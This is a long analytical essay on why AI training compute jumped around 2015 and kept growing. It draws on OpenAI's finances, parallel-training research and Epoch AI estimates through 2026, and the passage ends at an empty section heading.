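A firm that can afford a large run, and expects to do one eventually, may still do better to wait. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an interview with Filan, Sevilla, who led the 2022 study, estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been falling about threefold a year. Hardware was also giving about 35% more compute for the same money each year. At these rates, a firm that waited a year could get the same result for about a quarter of the price. The rates are only a rough guide to the years before 2015, but the same reasoning would have applied then, so a firm needed some reason to want the result early.

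In 2024, Sevilla told Filan that willingness to spend more money was the most important cause of recent growth in training compute, and that he could only guess how developers chose the amount. He was not discussing the 2015 break.

Commercial success may have made firms more willing to spend, and it came early enough to have contributed to the 2015 break. Sevilla and colleagues report that speech-recognition researchers came to favour deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. By 2012, four leading laboratories in the field agreed that it would bring major advances. In 2013 Google expected voice search to strain its data centres. A delay of two or three years between that demand and the first very large training runs is plausible, since firms had to hire people and install machines.

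This explanation fits GNMT, which Google built for a service with many users, but fits AlphaGo poorly, because nobody was going to buy a Go program. Popular products also increase spending on inference before they increase spending on training. They make a larger training run worthwhile only if the better model earns or saves enough to cover the extra cost.

Competition for researchers may have mattered too. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a record of the nonprofit's tax filings, lists pay of $1.9 million for Sutskever in 2016 and about $808,000 for Ian Goodfellow, another researcher. Once a firm pays that much, giving the same people more chips adds relatively little to its costs. According to Sutskever's email, DeepMind allowed 50 GPUs per researcher in one area of its work. Those GPUs would have cost $136,000 at the price implied by OpenAI's purchasing plan that month, about $2,700 each. That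 is less than a fifth of Sutskever's pay in 2017.

Compute can also replace researchers' time. Sutskever noted that Google had used about a hundred times more compute than usual to search for a good image classifier design, a job that normally took researchers many hours. Replacing researchers' time with compute becomes more attractive as their pay rises. But all of these figures date from 2016 or later, so they show that the incentive existed soon after the break, but not that it grew in 2015.

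### AlphaGo as a flagship

Sevilla and colleagues suggested that some of the largest models were "flagship" projects, a separate category on which companies would spend far more than usual. They said the media attention that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar attracted might have justified what they called extreme costs. They thought GPT-3 was different because OpenAI could sell access to it.

OpenAI's emails show that at least one developer thought an impressive demonstration could bring in both staff and money. In February 2016, weeks after DeepMind had made AlphaGo public, Musk wrote that OpenAI needed a significant result within six to nine months. He added that even a modest success would do if it caught the attention of the best researchers. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's need for funding would grow in step with its results. The following month its program for the video game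 Dota 2 beat top professional players in one-on-one matches, and Musk called the victory "the triggering event" for the organisation's next step.

AlphaGo's fame may have encouraged the projects that followed, but it can't explain AlphaGo itself, because DeepMind had to commit to the project before it was famous. Expected publicity could have motivated that decision, though DeepMind doesn't give its reasons in any of its published accounts or papers.

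The spending also needs less explanation than it seemed to in 2022. Sevilla and colleagues had in mind a cost of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, but most current estimates are below a tenth of that. A company with billions to spend doesn't need an extraordinary motive for a run that costs $600,000, or even $3 million. On Epoch AI's current list, SNM-skip used almost as much compute as the original AlphaGo and came out ten months earlier, though it wasn't built to win a public contest. If that entry is right, Google was willing to pay for runs of this size by 2014.

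The researchers themselves doubted the flagship idea. They asked whether AlphaGo was a unique project or whether the expected returns on some models had become much larger, and they left the question open. They could not answer it with their data on only 13 game-playing systems. The 95% interval for growth in the systems' compute ranged from decline to rapid growth, so there was no clear trend to compare AlphaGo with.

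### Scaling laws came after the break

Later on, developers had a more systematic reason to pay for large runs. Researchers found that a model's error falls along a predictable curve as training grows. In its simplest form, the relation is

L = (C₀ / C)^α,

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts new data, C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants found by experiment. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line sloping downwards.

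Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that α was about 0.05 for language models whose size was well matched to the compute available. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. That is a modest return on ten times the spending. But a developer can fit the line to cheap runs and predict roughly what loss an expensive one will reach, which makes the expensive run much less risky. Some risk remains because the loss does not predict which new abilities a model will have.

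Kaplan and colleagues published this result in January 2020, more than four years after AlphaGo. Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had reported similar regularities in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition in December 2017, 26 months after AlphaGo. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 study that, in many fields, more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance. These findings could have encouraged spending on GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020, but they can't explain a break in 2015 unless firms knew about them privately years before publication.

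OpenAI's researchers did not all believe in scale from the start. In February 2016 Sutskever, who had recently left Google, wrote to Musk that large clusters were well worth having but "play a less important role" than ideas and the people who produce them. In June 2017 he wrote that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". He may have overstated both views, since in the first email he was trying to persuade an impatient donor that AI was not simply a matter of effort, and in the second he was asking for more GPUs. Still, the change fits OpenAI's account that its work on Dota 2 in 2017 showed it would need far more compute than it had imagined.

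### What OpenAI could afford

OpenAI is a useful test of whether ability to spend mattered, because by 2017 it had skilled researchers and was eager to train larger models but had much less money than Google. Its founders had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

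Musk's testimony is roughly consistent with this. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure, he testified that he gave $38 million (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). A jury rejected the suit that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The tax filings list about $133 million in donations from 2016 to 2020. Fortune (2019) was probably treating the announced commitment as money already received when it wrote of a "$1 billion endowment".

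The filings collected by ProPublica also show how OpenAI's spending changed.

| Year | Donations ($ million) | Total expenses | Salaries | All other expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 14.6 | 14.0 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 13.2 | 38.4 |

In two years, salaries doubled and the other expenses grew more than eightfold. The last column includes staff benefits and rent as well as computing, so OpenAI's cloud bill for 2017 can't have been more than about $14 million. In *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, Civic Intelligence's breakdown of the 2018 filing, about $31 million remains after pay, rent, legal fees and the other itemised costs. Most of that was probably cloud computing, because the nonprofit's own equipment had cost only $1.9 million, far too little for the experiments it was running.

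That small sum also suggests that OpenAI never bought the cluster it wanted. In July 2017 Sutskever proposed expanding from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. The hardware would cost up to $12 million, and running it for a year would cost another $5 million to $6 million. The total was about 60% of everything OpenAI spent in 2017, but less than ten hours of Alphabet's research and development spending. By Sutskever's estimate, Google Brain already had around 100,000 GPUs. Fortune noted that OpenAI was also at a disadvantage because the corporate laboratories often belonged to cloud companies and did not have to pay market rates for computing.

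Donations could not keep up with OpenAI's expenses. It says it realised in early 2017 that it would eventually need billions of dollars a year. Later that year its founders discussed setting up a for-profit company, and Musk withheld funding while they argued about who would control it. He left the board in February 2018. The 2018 donations in the table include $20 million pledged in 2017, so new support was probably falling while expenses rose by 80%. In December 2018 Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

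In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) said it had decided to "scale much faster than we'd planned" and would have to invest billions in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. The new structure also let it offer employees shares, so compute was not the only reason for the change. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later. In *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, Vanian (2019) called even that "petty cash" compared with what OpenAI would need.

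### Which runs needed the new money?

Even at rental prices, GPT-3 would have cost at most about $18 million in 2020, including experiments and failed attempts, or a little over a third of what OpenAI's nonprofit spent in 2018. OpenAI could probably have paid for that compute with donations if it had given up much of its other work and a cloud company had already had a suitable cluster.

It could not have done the same for GPT-4. Including experiments, GPT-4 would have cost between $48 million and $160 million, even for a developer that already had access to the $800 million worth of hardware. Ability to pay therefore became a firm limit somewhere between the two models. By 2025, OpenAI was paying Microsoft $17.2 billion a year, according to leaked accounts reported by Quartz (2026). That was more than 300 times the nonprofit's total expenses in 2018.

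The order of events at OpenAI suggests that willingness to spend triggered the rise in its spending, and that ability to pay limited it. Its leaders first concluded that larger experiments were worth the cost, then found that donations would not pay for enough of them, and then changed the organisation's structure to raise more money. Most of the evidence comes from emails that OpenAI chose to publish in order to show that Musk had agreed a for-profit company was necessary, so it may exaggerate how clear the need for money was at the time. OpenAI's tax filings, submitted long before the lawsuit, at least confirm that its spending was rising quickly and shifting away from salaries.

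None of this shows why Google trained larger models in 2015. OpenAI's founders announced it that December, two months after AlphaGo, so OpenAI has no earlier period to compare. It also had to find investors, whereas Google already had plenty of money.

Willingness to spend also has a weakness as an explanation, because enthusiasm for AI doesn't seem to have been enough to drive compute upwards. When OpenAI extended its data back to 1959, it found that the field's booms and slumps had little effect on the growth of training runs. It thought growth before 2012 was probably slow because of limits on how much compute a project could use, as well as how much people would spend.

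In June 2017, Sutskever wrote that a large cluster used to let a laboratory run more experiments at once but not run a single large experiment quickly, which was why an academic group could compete with Google. If he was right, Google could have paid for a much larger run in 2013 but would have gained little from it.

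## Could new chips and better parallel training explain the jump?

Sutskever's remark suggests a different explanation of the break: the jump came when engineers learned to make many chips work on one model.

OpenAI made a version of this argument in 2018, when it divided the history of large training runs into four eras. Before 2012, researchers rarely used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, few had the software to train on many GPUs, and most large results came from one to eight of them, using about 9e16 to 9e18 FLOP in total. From 2014 to 2016, the largest runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, each about five times as fast as the earlier ones, and reached 9e18 to 9e20 FLOP. OpenAI thought even larger runs had limited value then because adding chips brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, new methods and faster hardware let some projects train on hundreds or thousands of chips.

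### Why extra chips stopped helping

Data parallelism is the most common way to train one model on many chips. Every chip holds a copy of the network. At each training step, each chip processes its share of a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the errors on those examples. The chips then average their gradients and all make the same change to their copies.

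Exchanging gradients between chips takes time, since each chip training a network the size of AlphaGo Zero's produces nearly 0.2 gigabytes of them at every step. Batch size would limit parallel training even if the exchange were instant. Each chip needs a reasonable number of examples to stay busy, so more chips require larger batches, and beyond some size, larger batches no longer improve each step.

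This happens because the gradient from one batch only estimates the gradient for all the data. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch size makes each step noticeably better. Once the batch is so large that another batch of the same size would give almost the same gradient, doubling it doubles the computation for almost no benefit.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, expressed the trade-off as a formula. Let S be the number of steps that a model needs to reach a given level of performance, and E the number of examples it processes on the way. If S_min and E_min are the lowest possible values of each, then

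(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1.

The critical batch size is E_min / S_min. The number of steps determines how long training takes when there are enough chips, and the number of examples determines how much compute it uses. The formula gives these values:

| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
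| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Extra chips are worth buying up to the critical size. Going from a tenth of that size to the full size takes ten times as many chips, but makes training 5.5 times faster and less than doubles the compute. Another tenfold increase would shorten training by only 45% and multiply the compute by 5.5. A rich company could have paid for that, but most of the extra operations would have been wasted.

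The limit varies enormously between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes from 20 images, for a small network that compressed pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million observations for OpenAI's Dota 2 program. They could predict the limit to within an order of magnitude from the noise in the gradient, using

B ≈ V / |G|²,

where |G| is the length of the true gradient and V is the total variance of the estimate from a single example. Harder tasks tend to have noisier gradients and therefore allow larger batches. Making the network bigger has little effect by itself. The critical size also typically grows tenfold or more during training, as the gradient shrinks.

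The derivation relies on simplifications, some of which the researchers call unfounded, and they lacked the resources to measure the full trade-off for Dota 2. But experiments at Google found the same pattern. For *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained 168,160 networks across 35 combinations of model, data and training algorithm. In every combination, larger batches first reduced the number of training steps in proportion, then by less, and finally not at all. The largest useful batch depended more on the model and the algorithm than on the data. For example, momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, made much larger batches useful. A better algorithm could therefore raise the limit without new hardware.

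### Training in an hour

Researchers did not always reach the limit. For several years they trained networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with much smaller batches than later proved possible, as McCandlish and colleagues point out. In one early attempt, increasing the batch from 128 images to 1,024 had raised the error by 1%.

*Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) showed how to avoid most of this loss. Its main rule was to multiply the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, by the same factor as the batch size. If the gradient hardly changes over k small steps, one step k times as long should end in nearly the same place. The rule fails early in training, when the network is changing quickly, so the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first five passes through the data.

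The team, all at Facebook, used this method to train ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, in one hour on 256 GPUs with batches of 8,192 images. Training to the same accuracy had taken 29 hours on eight GPUs with batches of 256. Using 32 times as many GPUs therefore made training 29 times faster, about 90% of the ideal speedup. With batches larger than about 8,000 images, accuracy fell quickly.

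*Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) then cut the time for the same network to 15 minutes with 1,024 GPUs and batches of about 32,000 images. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017) describes a run of under 30 minutes on a cluster of Google's TPUs. The run started with batches of 8,192 and doubled the batch size a third of the way through, which fits the finding that the critical batch size grows during training. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (2017) reports that 1,024 ordinary processors trained AlexNet in 11 minutes, a job that had taken its developers five to six days on two GPUs.

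These runs needed no more operations than before, but they matter for the compute trend because a developer who can keep 256 GPUs busy can fit far more training into a month. The learning-rate rule cost nothing, and Facebook's servers communicated over standard Ethernet. This suggests that image training before 2017 was held back partly because laboratories didn't know how to make full use of the chips they already had.

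### Work that divides easily

Some kinds of work avoid the batch limit almost entirely. One is architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs to find a good one. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) describes a version developed at Google, in which a controller network proposed designs for image-recognition networks. The system trained each candidate and measured its accuracy, and the controller used the scores to propose better ones. The search tried 12,800 designs. Each trained on a single GPU, so 800 GPUs could train 800 candidates at once, and only the controller's updates had to travel between machines.

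OpenAI estimated its compute from the hardware:

800 GPUs × 28 days × 4.2e12 FLOP per second × 0.33 ≈ 31 petaflop/s-days,

where 4.2e12 is the peak speed of Nvidia's K40 GPU and 0.33 is the assumed fraction of that speed in use. One petaflop/s-day is 1e15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64e19 FLOP, so the total is about 2.7e21 FLOP.

The same method can separate the effect of more chips from that of faster chips. The table uses AlexNet's two GPUs as the baseline and also includes the original AlphaGo. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on 50 GPUs (assumed here to be K80s) in three stages that lasted about three weeks, one day and one week.

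| | AlexNet (2012) | AlphaGo (2015) | Architecture search (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2 | 50 | 800 |
| Days | 5.5 | 29 | 28 |
| Peak speed of each GPU (FLOP per second) | 1.58e12 | 8.5e12 | 4.2e12 |
| Total at 33% of peak (FLOP) | 5.0e17 | 3.5e20 | 2.7e21 |
| Gain from more GPUs | – | 25-fold | 400-fold |
| Gain from longer training | – | 5.3-fold | 5.1-fold |
| Gain from faster GPUs | – | 5.4-fold | 2.7-fold |
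| Total gain | – | about 710-fold | about 5,400-fold |

Using more GPUs contributed the most in both cases. Faster GPUs helped, but other developers could buy them too, so they cannot explain why a few models used far more compute than others from the same time. Google's TPUs are the exception, but they affected AlphaGo Zero's compute, not the original AlphaGo's.

The length of the search is uncertain. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, a team that included both developers of the original search, give 28 days in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017). *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives two weeks. *Accelerating Neural Architecture Search using Performance Prediction* (2017) puts the total at 10,000 GPU-days, which is 12.5 days on 800 GPUs. OpenAI counted the operations directly and got 22 petaflop/s-days. The true total may therefore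 be half the figure in the table, but the 400-fold gain from more GPUs would not change.

Self-play can be split across machines just as well. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a method called expert iteration. A search program looks many moves ahead to find a strong move, a network learns to predict such moves, and the improved network then guides the next round of searches. Most of the time goes into searching, and different machines can search different positions independently. Each result is less than a kilobyte, so even very slow connections suffice.

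DeepMind used a similar method for AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's approach to chess and shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that they used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network, with batches of 4,096 positions. The limits of data parallelism applied only to the 64 training chips.

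Both methods avoid the batch limit because most of their operations do not go into one model's learning, so it is debatable whether those operations count as training compute. By OpenAI's direct count, each candidate in the architecture search took about 1.5e17 FLOP, a third of AlexNet's total. A database that counted only the final model's learning would leave out most of the search. Sevilla and colleagues included the whole search as one model and listed it among those that could fall on either side of their dividing line. Epoch AI's current figure for AlphaGo Zero probably counts only the learning and leaves out the games. If every entry were counted that way, the clearest examples of new parallel methods would largely disappear from the trend they are supposed to explain.

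### Too late for AlphaGo

The dates are a bigger problem for the technical explanation. Google's architecture search appeared in November 2016, Facebook's one-hour result in June 2017 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. The original AlphaGo came before all of them, and its total training compute falls well within OpenAI's range for 2014 to 2016.

For the three-week stage, DeepMind also used an existing training method, a form of data parallelism that Google had published in 2012. Each of the 50 GPUs processed 16 positions at a time and sent in its gradient when it was ready, without waiting for the others. Some gradients therefore came from an outdated copy of the network, and DeepMind discarded any that were more than 100 steps old. If parallel training had been the only obstacle, Google could have attempted a run on this scale well before 2015.

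The documented training run for GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, took nine days on 96 GPUs, or about 2.1e20 FLOP. That is less compute than AlphaGo used, and the run stayed within the limit of 100 GPUs. Epoch AI lists GNMT at 6.6e21 FLOP, far above the earlier range, which would make it a better case for a new technical era, but that figure probably depends on a rough adjustment in OpenAI's notes. The notes multiply the compute of the documented run by about 32, because Google trained the version it put into service on 100 to 1,000 times as much data but passed through it once instead of ten times. The result matches Epoch AI's figure almost exactly. The adjustment would also explain why the entry seemed to imply a run of about 300 days.

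The technical explanation is a better fit for the steep rise in the compute record in 2014, which came just as OpenAI's era of 10 to 100 GPUs began. But this match is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI identified its eras from a chart of large training runs and would almost certainly have placed them where the chart showed a change.

### Was the compute already there?

Epoch AI has suggested that machine learning was in a compute overhang from 2010 to 2018, meaning that experiments used much less compute than was available and affordable. On this account, developers discovered that deep learning improved with scale and quickly expanded their small GPU clusters. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed. Epoch AI considers this explanation of the slowdown around 2018 plausible but is not confident in it.

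The threshold is about right for the hardware of the time. A hundred K80s running for a month at a third of their peak speed would perform about 7e20 FLOP, so reaching 1e22 FLOP in a month would take about 1,400 of them. Few laboratories could assemble that many by borrowing machines from other projects.

In 2012, the government's Titan supercomputer could in theory have performed almost 50,000 times AlexNet's training compute in a month. But if nobody could train one network on thousands of GPUs, most of that compute was unusable. Some of it seems to have been usable, because researchers were training on ImageNet with small batches, and a simple change to the learning rate was enough to train with larger batches on many more GPUs.

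An overhang also makes a sudden jump easier to explain without a sudden increase in wealth. A firm that uses a tiny part of its machines for research can multiply that part many times before it has to buy more.

The technical barrier to growth past the threshold was partly financial, because developers had to pay for engineers as well as chips. Sevilla and colleagues note that developers had to split the largest networks into groups of layers and train these on different chips, which often took a dedicated team. Mistakes were also expensive. After training GPT-3, OpenAI discovered that a bug had left some test material in the training data, but it could not afford to train the model again.

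### The same methods with fewer chips

Better parallel methods make spending useful, but they do not pay for the chips. The number of chips that a developer can usefully put into one project is roughly

n = min(n_money, n_method),

where n_money is the number it can afford and n_method is the number that its training method can keep busy. If Sutskever was right about the early years, Google's limit was then n_method. When n_method rises, rich developers can expand at once, while others stay where they were. The 400-fold increase in GPUs between AlexNet and the architecture search needed both limits to rise, so there is no way to divide it into a part due to money and a part due to technique.

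If technique was the only obstacle, small groups should also have produced very large runs soon after a method became public. If money still mattered, they should have used the same method with far fewer chips.

Architecture search gives an unusually clean comparison. *Designing Neural Network Architectures using Reinforcement Learning* (Baker, Gupta and colleagues, 2016) presented a similar search at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the same month as Google's paper. The MIT team used 10 GPUs for eight to ten days on each set of images and trained 2,700 networks. Google used at least 100 times as many GPU-days to train fewer than five times as many networks, partly because it trained each for 50 passes through the data instead of 20. Baker and colleagues also restricted the designs their program could try, and blamed most of these restrictions on "limited hardware". If a K40 cost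 about $5,000, like a K80 at its launch, Google's 800 GPUs would have cost $4 million and ten of them $50,000.

Self-play is another case in which a university group had an idea at least as early as a company, and the company used it on a much larger scale. Anthony and colleagues, at University College London, published expert iteration five months before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. They tested it on Hex, a simpler board game, and beat a former champion program. One improvement would have required more than 100,000 games between strong players, which they called "well beyond our computation resources". AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games.

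These methods later needed less compute. Zoph and colleagues cut Google's own search to four days on 500 faster GPUs, mainly by having the controller design a small building block instead of a whole network. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a strong chess program that trained in 2.5 days on eight consumer GPUs. Small groups could therefore use the new methods productively, but their training runs were not near the top of the compute trend.

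Some cases fit less well. Carnegie Mellon's poker program Libratus, which also learned through self-play, used at least 1e20 FLOP, so an academic group with access to enough machines can evidently reach that level when the work divides easily. Companies with both the money and the method did not always do large training runs. Facebook published the best-known large-batch method, but none of its listed models from late 2015 to 2017 reached 1e20 FLOP. Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind most later language models, in June 2017 with only about 8e18 FLOP, by OpenAI's estimate.

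By 2018, parallel training techniques were no longer the main limit on some kinds of work. OpenAI pointed out that developers could combine architecture search with large-batch training. Searching 800 designs at once, with 256 GPUs for each, would take 204,800 GPUs, about twice as many as Sutskever thought Google Brain had. OpenAI expected cost to become the limit eventually.

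## Do the largest runs still follow the largest budgets?

Developers have spent far more on training since 2018, which allows a further test of the budget hypothesis. If budgets set the scale of training, compute should have grown in step with spending since the break, and the companies that spent the most should have trained the largest models.

### What growth since 2018 consisted of

Epoch AI divided the growth in frontier models' compute since 2018 between the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed of each chip. Growth rates multiply, so their logarithms add, and the share of the total due to one part that grows g-fold a year is

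share = ln g / (sum of the three logarithms).

| Part | Growth per year (80% interval) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold (1.50 to 1.91) | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold (1.37 to 1.71) | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold (1.36 to 1.48) | about 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, a little less than the 4.2-fold growth in compute, because developers disclose different details for different models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Epoch AI left out a possible fourth factor, the fraction of peak speed that chips reach, because it had estimates for only 22 models. That fraction seemed to be rising by about 10% a year.

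Buying more chips clearly increases spending. A longer run also costs more by the amortised method, but the developer doesn't have to buy anything extra, only keep the chips from other work for longer. Together, more chips and longer runs made chip-hours grow 2.6-fold a year, close to the 2.4-fold annual growth in the cost of the largest runs. The two rates are close partly because the cost estimates use chip-hours where developers disclose them.

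Speed per chip rose 1.41-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that operations per dollar rose 1.35-fold, so a typical chip became only about 4% more expensive each year. Nearly three-quarters of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from developers paying for more chip-hours, by using more chips and running them for longer.

The increase in training compute from AlexNet to the original AlphaGo divides in a similar way. On the same logarithmic scale, about half came from more GPUs, a quarter from longer training and a quarter from faster GPUs. This is only one pair of models, but it gives no sign that the first large-scale model reached its level of compute differently from later ones.

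Runs can't keep getting longer forever, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose these together improve at a continuous rate r. The value of a run of length L that ends on a fixed date is then proportional to

L × e^(−rL),

which is highest when L = 1/r. By Epoch AI's estimates, algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, though the 90% interval stretches from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would have to buy 2.6 times as many chips each year, instead of 1.7 times, to keep chip-hours growing at the same rate. The purchase price of hardware would then matter more than it has so far.

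### The forecast that money would run out

In 2018, Carey tried to calculate when the trend that OpenAI had just described would become too expensive to continue. The compute used in the largest runs was growing about tenfold a year, while the cost of an operation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

Carey started from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. For the most that a private company could spend on one run, Carey chose $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year. The cost could therefore grow 2,000-fold, which would take

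log₁₀(2,000) × (1.1 to 1.4 years) ≈ 3.7 to 4.6 years.

Carey rounded this to between 3.5 and 4.5 years, so companies would have had to drop out between early 2022 and early 2023. A government willing to spend 1% of US economic output, or $200 billion, could have continued for five to six years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional committee that the trend would last another five years with existing hardware technology, which Carey considered a bold prediction.

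Carey described these figures as upper bounds, and the trend did end much sooner. Had it continued until spring 2022, the largest run would have used about 1.1e27 FLOP and cost $20 billion. PaLM, the largest model that Google published that April, used 2.5e24 FLOP and cost about $3 million. Its compute was more than 400 times below the old trend, but its cost was thousands of times below the supposed limit, so a shortage of money can't explain the shortfall in compute.

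The forecast also overestimated the cost of computing. A run of 1.1e27 FLOP would cost about $1.1 billion at the price per operation that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4. Most of the overestimate comes from Carey's high starting figure for AlphaGo Zero.

Sevilla and colleagues gave four possible explanations for the slower growth in training compute among the models they called large-scale. Companies might have reached the most they were willing to pay, chips might have been scarce, larger runs might have become harder to engineer, or firms might have stopped disclosing their largest models. The first explanation has held up least well, since any spending limit could only have been temporary. When the study appeared in February 2022, no run on Epoch AI's current list had cost more than about $4 million. Three and a half years later, Grok 4 cost $500 million.

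### The record in December 2026

Grok 4 held the record with 5e26 FLOP until September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Our World in Data reports Epoch AI's estimate of about 9.4e26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, the highest for any model. Training compute grew about fourfold a year from ResNeXt-101 32x48d, the largest model of early 2018 apart from the Go programs, to GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI's cost table has no entry for GPT-6 Astra. At Grok 4's price per operation, its training run would have cost $940 million, or about $660 million if OpenAI's chips had improved at the usual rate since Grok 4. Either sum is roughly a twentieth of the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025.

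The seven models with the most compute all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, so very large budgets seem necessary at this scale. But among companies that can pay, the ranking by compute doesn't match the ranking by wealth.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | $40 million | 5.3e17 |
| Amazon Titan | Amazon | September 2023 | 4.8e24 | $8 million | 6.0e17 |
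| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 1.0e25 | $10 million | 1.0e18 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | $30 million | 1.7e18 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | $50 million | 7.6e17 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | $500 million | 1.0e18 |

A run's compute follows its cost fairly closely. The most expensive run in the table cost more than 60 times as much as the cheapest, while FLOP per dollar varies only about threefold. Some of this agreement may be circular. According to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its cost or its scores on standard tests.

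Company budgets are a much poorer guide to the size of training runs. Amazon had the largest research budget that Carey listed in 2018, but five years later it trained Titan with half the compute that Inflection AI, a start-up, used for Inflection-2. Alphabet could have paid for a run like Grok 4's many times over, since that run cost only 0.6% of the $85 billion that Alphabet planned to invest in 2025, mainly in data centres.

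The Chinese company DeepSeek became the best-known example of cheap training. Its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 put the cost of training the model at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. This excluded earlier research and experiments. The model used about 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per weight per token, that is 3.3e24 FLOP, or 5.9e17 FLOP per dollar, about the same as GPT-4 or Titan. DeepSeek's run was cheap mainly because it was small, using less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1-405B. Its success is evidence that a good model needs less compute than people had assumed, but it does not weaken the link between a run's compute and its cost.

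### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

OpenAI broke its own pattern in 2025. Each new generation of its GPT models had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. On that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Instead it used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in the newsletter Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

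OpenAI's spending was rising quickly at the time, but the company did not have enough chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP would have used at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI needed many of the same chips to serve its users and run experiments. To release a model 100 times larger every two years, it would have had to expand its computing capacity tenfold each year, which Josh You considered unrealistic.

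Observers thought only xAI's Colossus was large enough for such a run at a single site, so other companies would have had to connect several data centres and accept lower efficiency. Two of the explanations from 2022, scarce chips and difficult engineering, therefore applied again three years later. Companies can overcome both by spending more, but they have to wait for data centres to be built.

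OpenAI also had a cheaper way to improve its models: reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. For a while, adding more of this after pretraining gave similar gains for a small fraction of the cost. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite its better pretraining result. The comparison is rough because the companies measured pretraining on different data and the tests used different settings.

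Grok 4's reception suggests that a much larger training run is not always worth its price. Transformer reported that people did not rate the model as markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which had used less compute. Andrew Lohn, whose earlier analysis found the slowdown after 2017, thought xAI had tried to get results by spending heavily because good algorithms are harder to find.

### Where Anthropic's money goes

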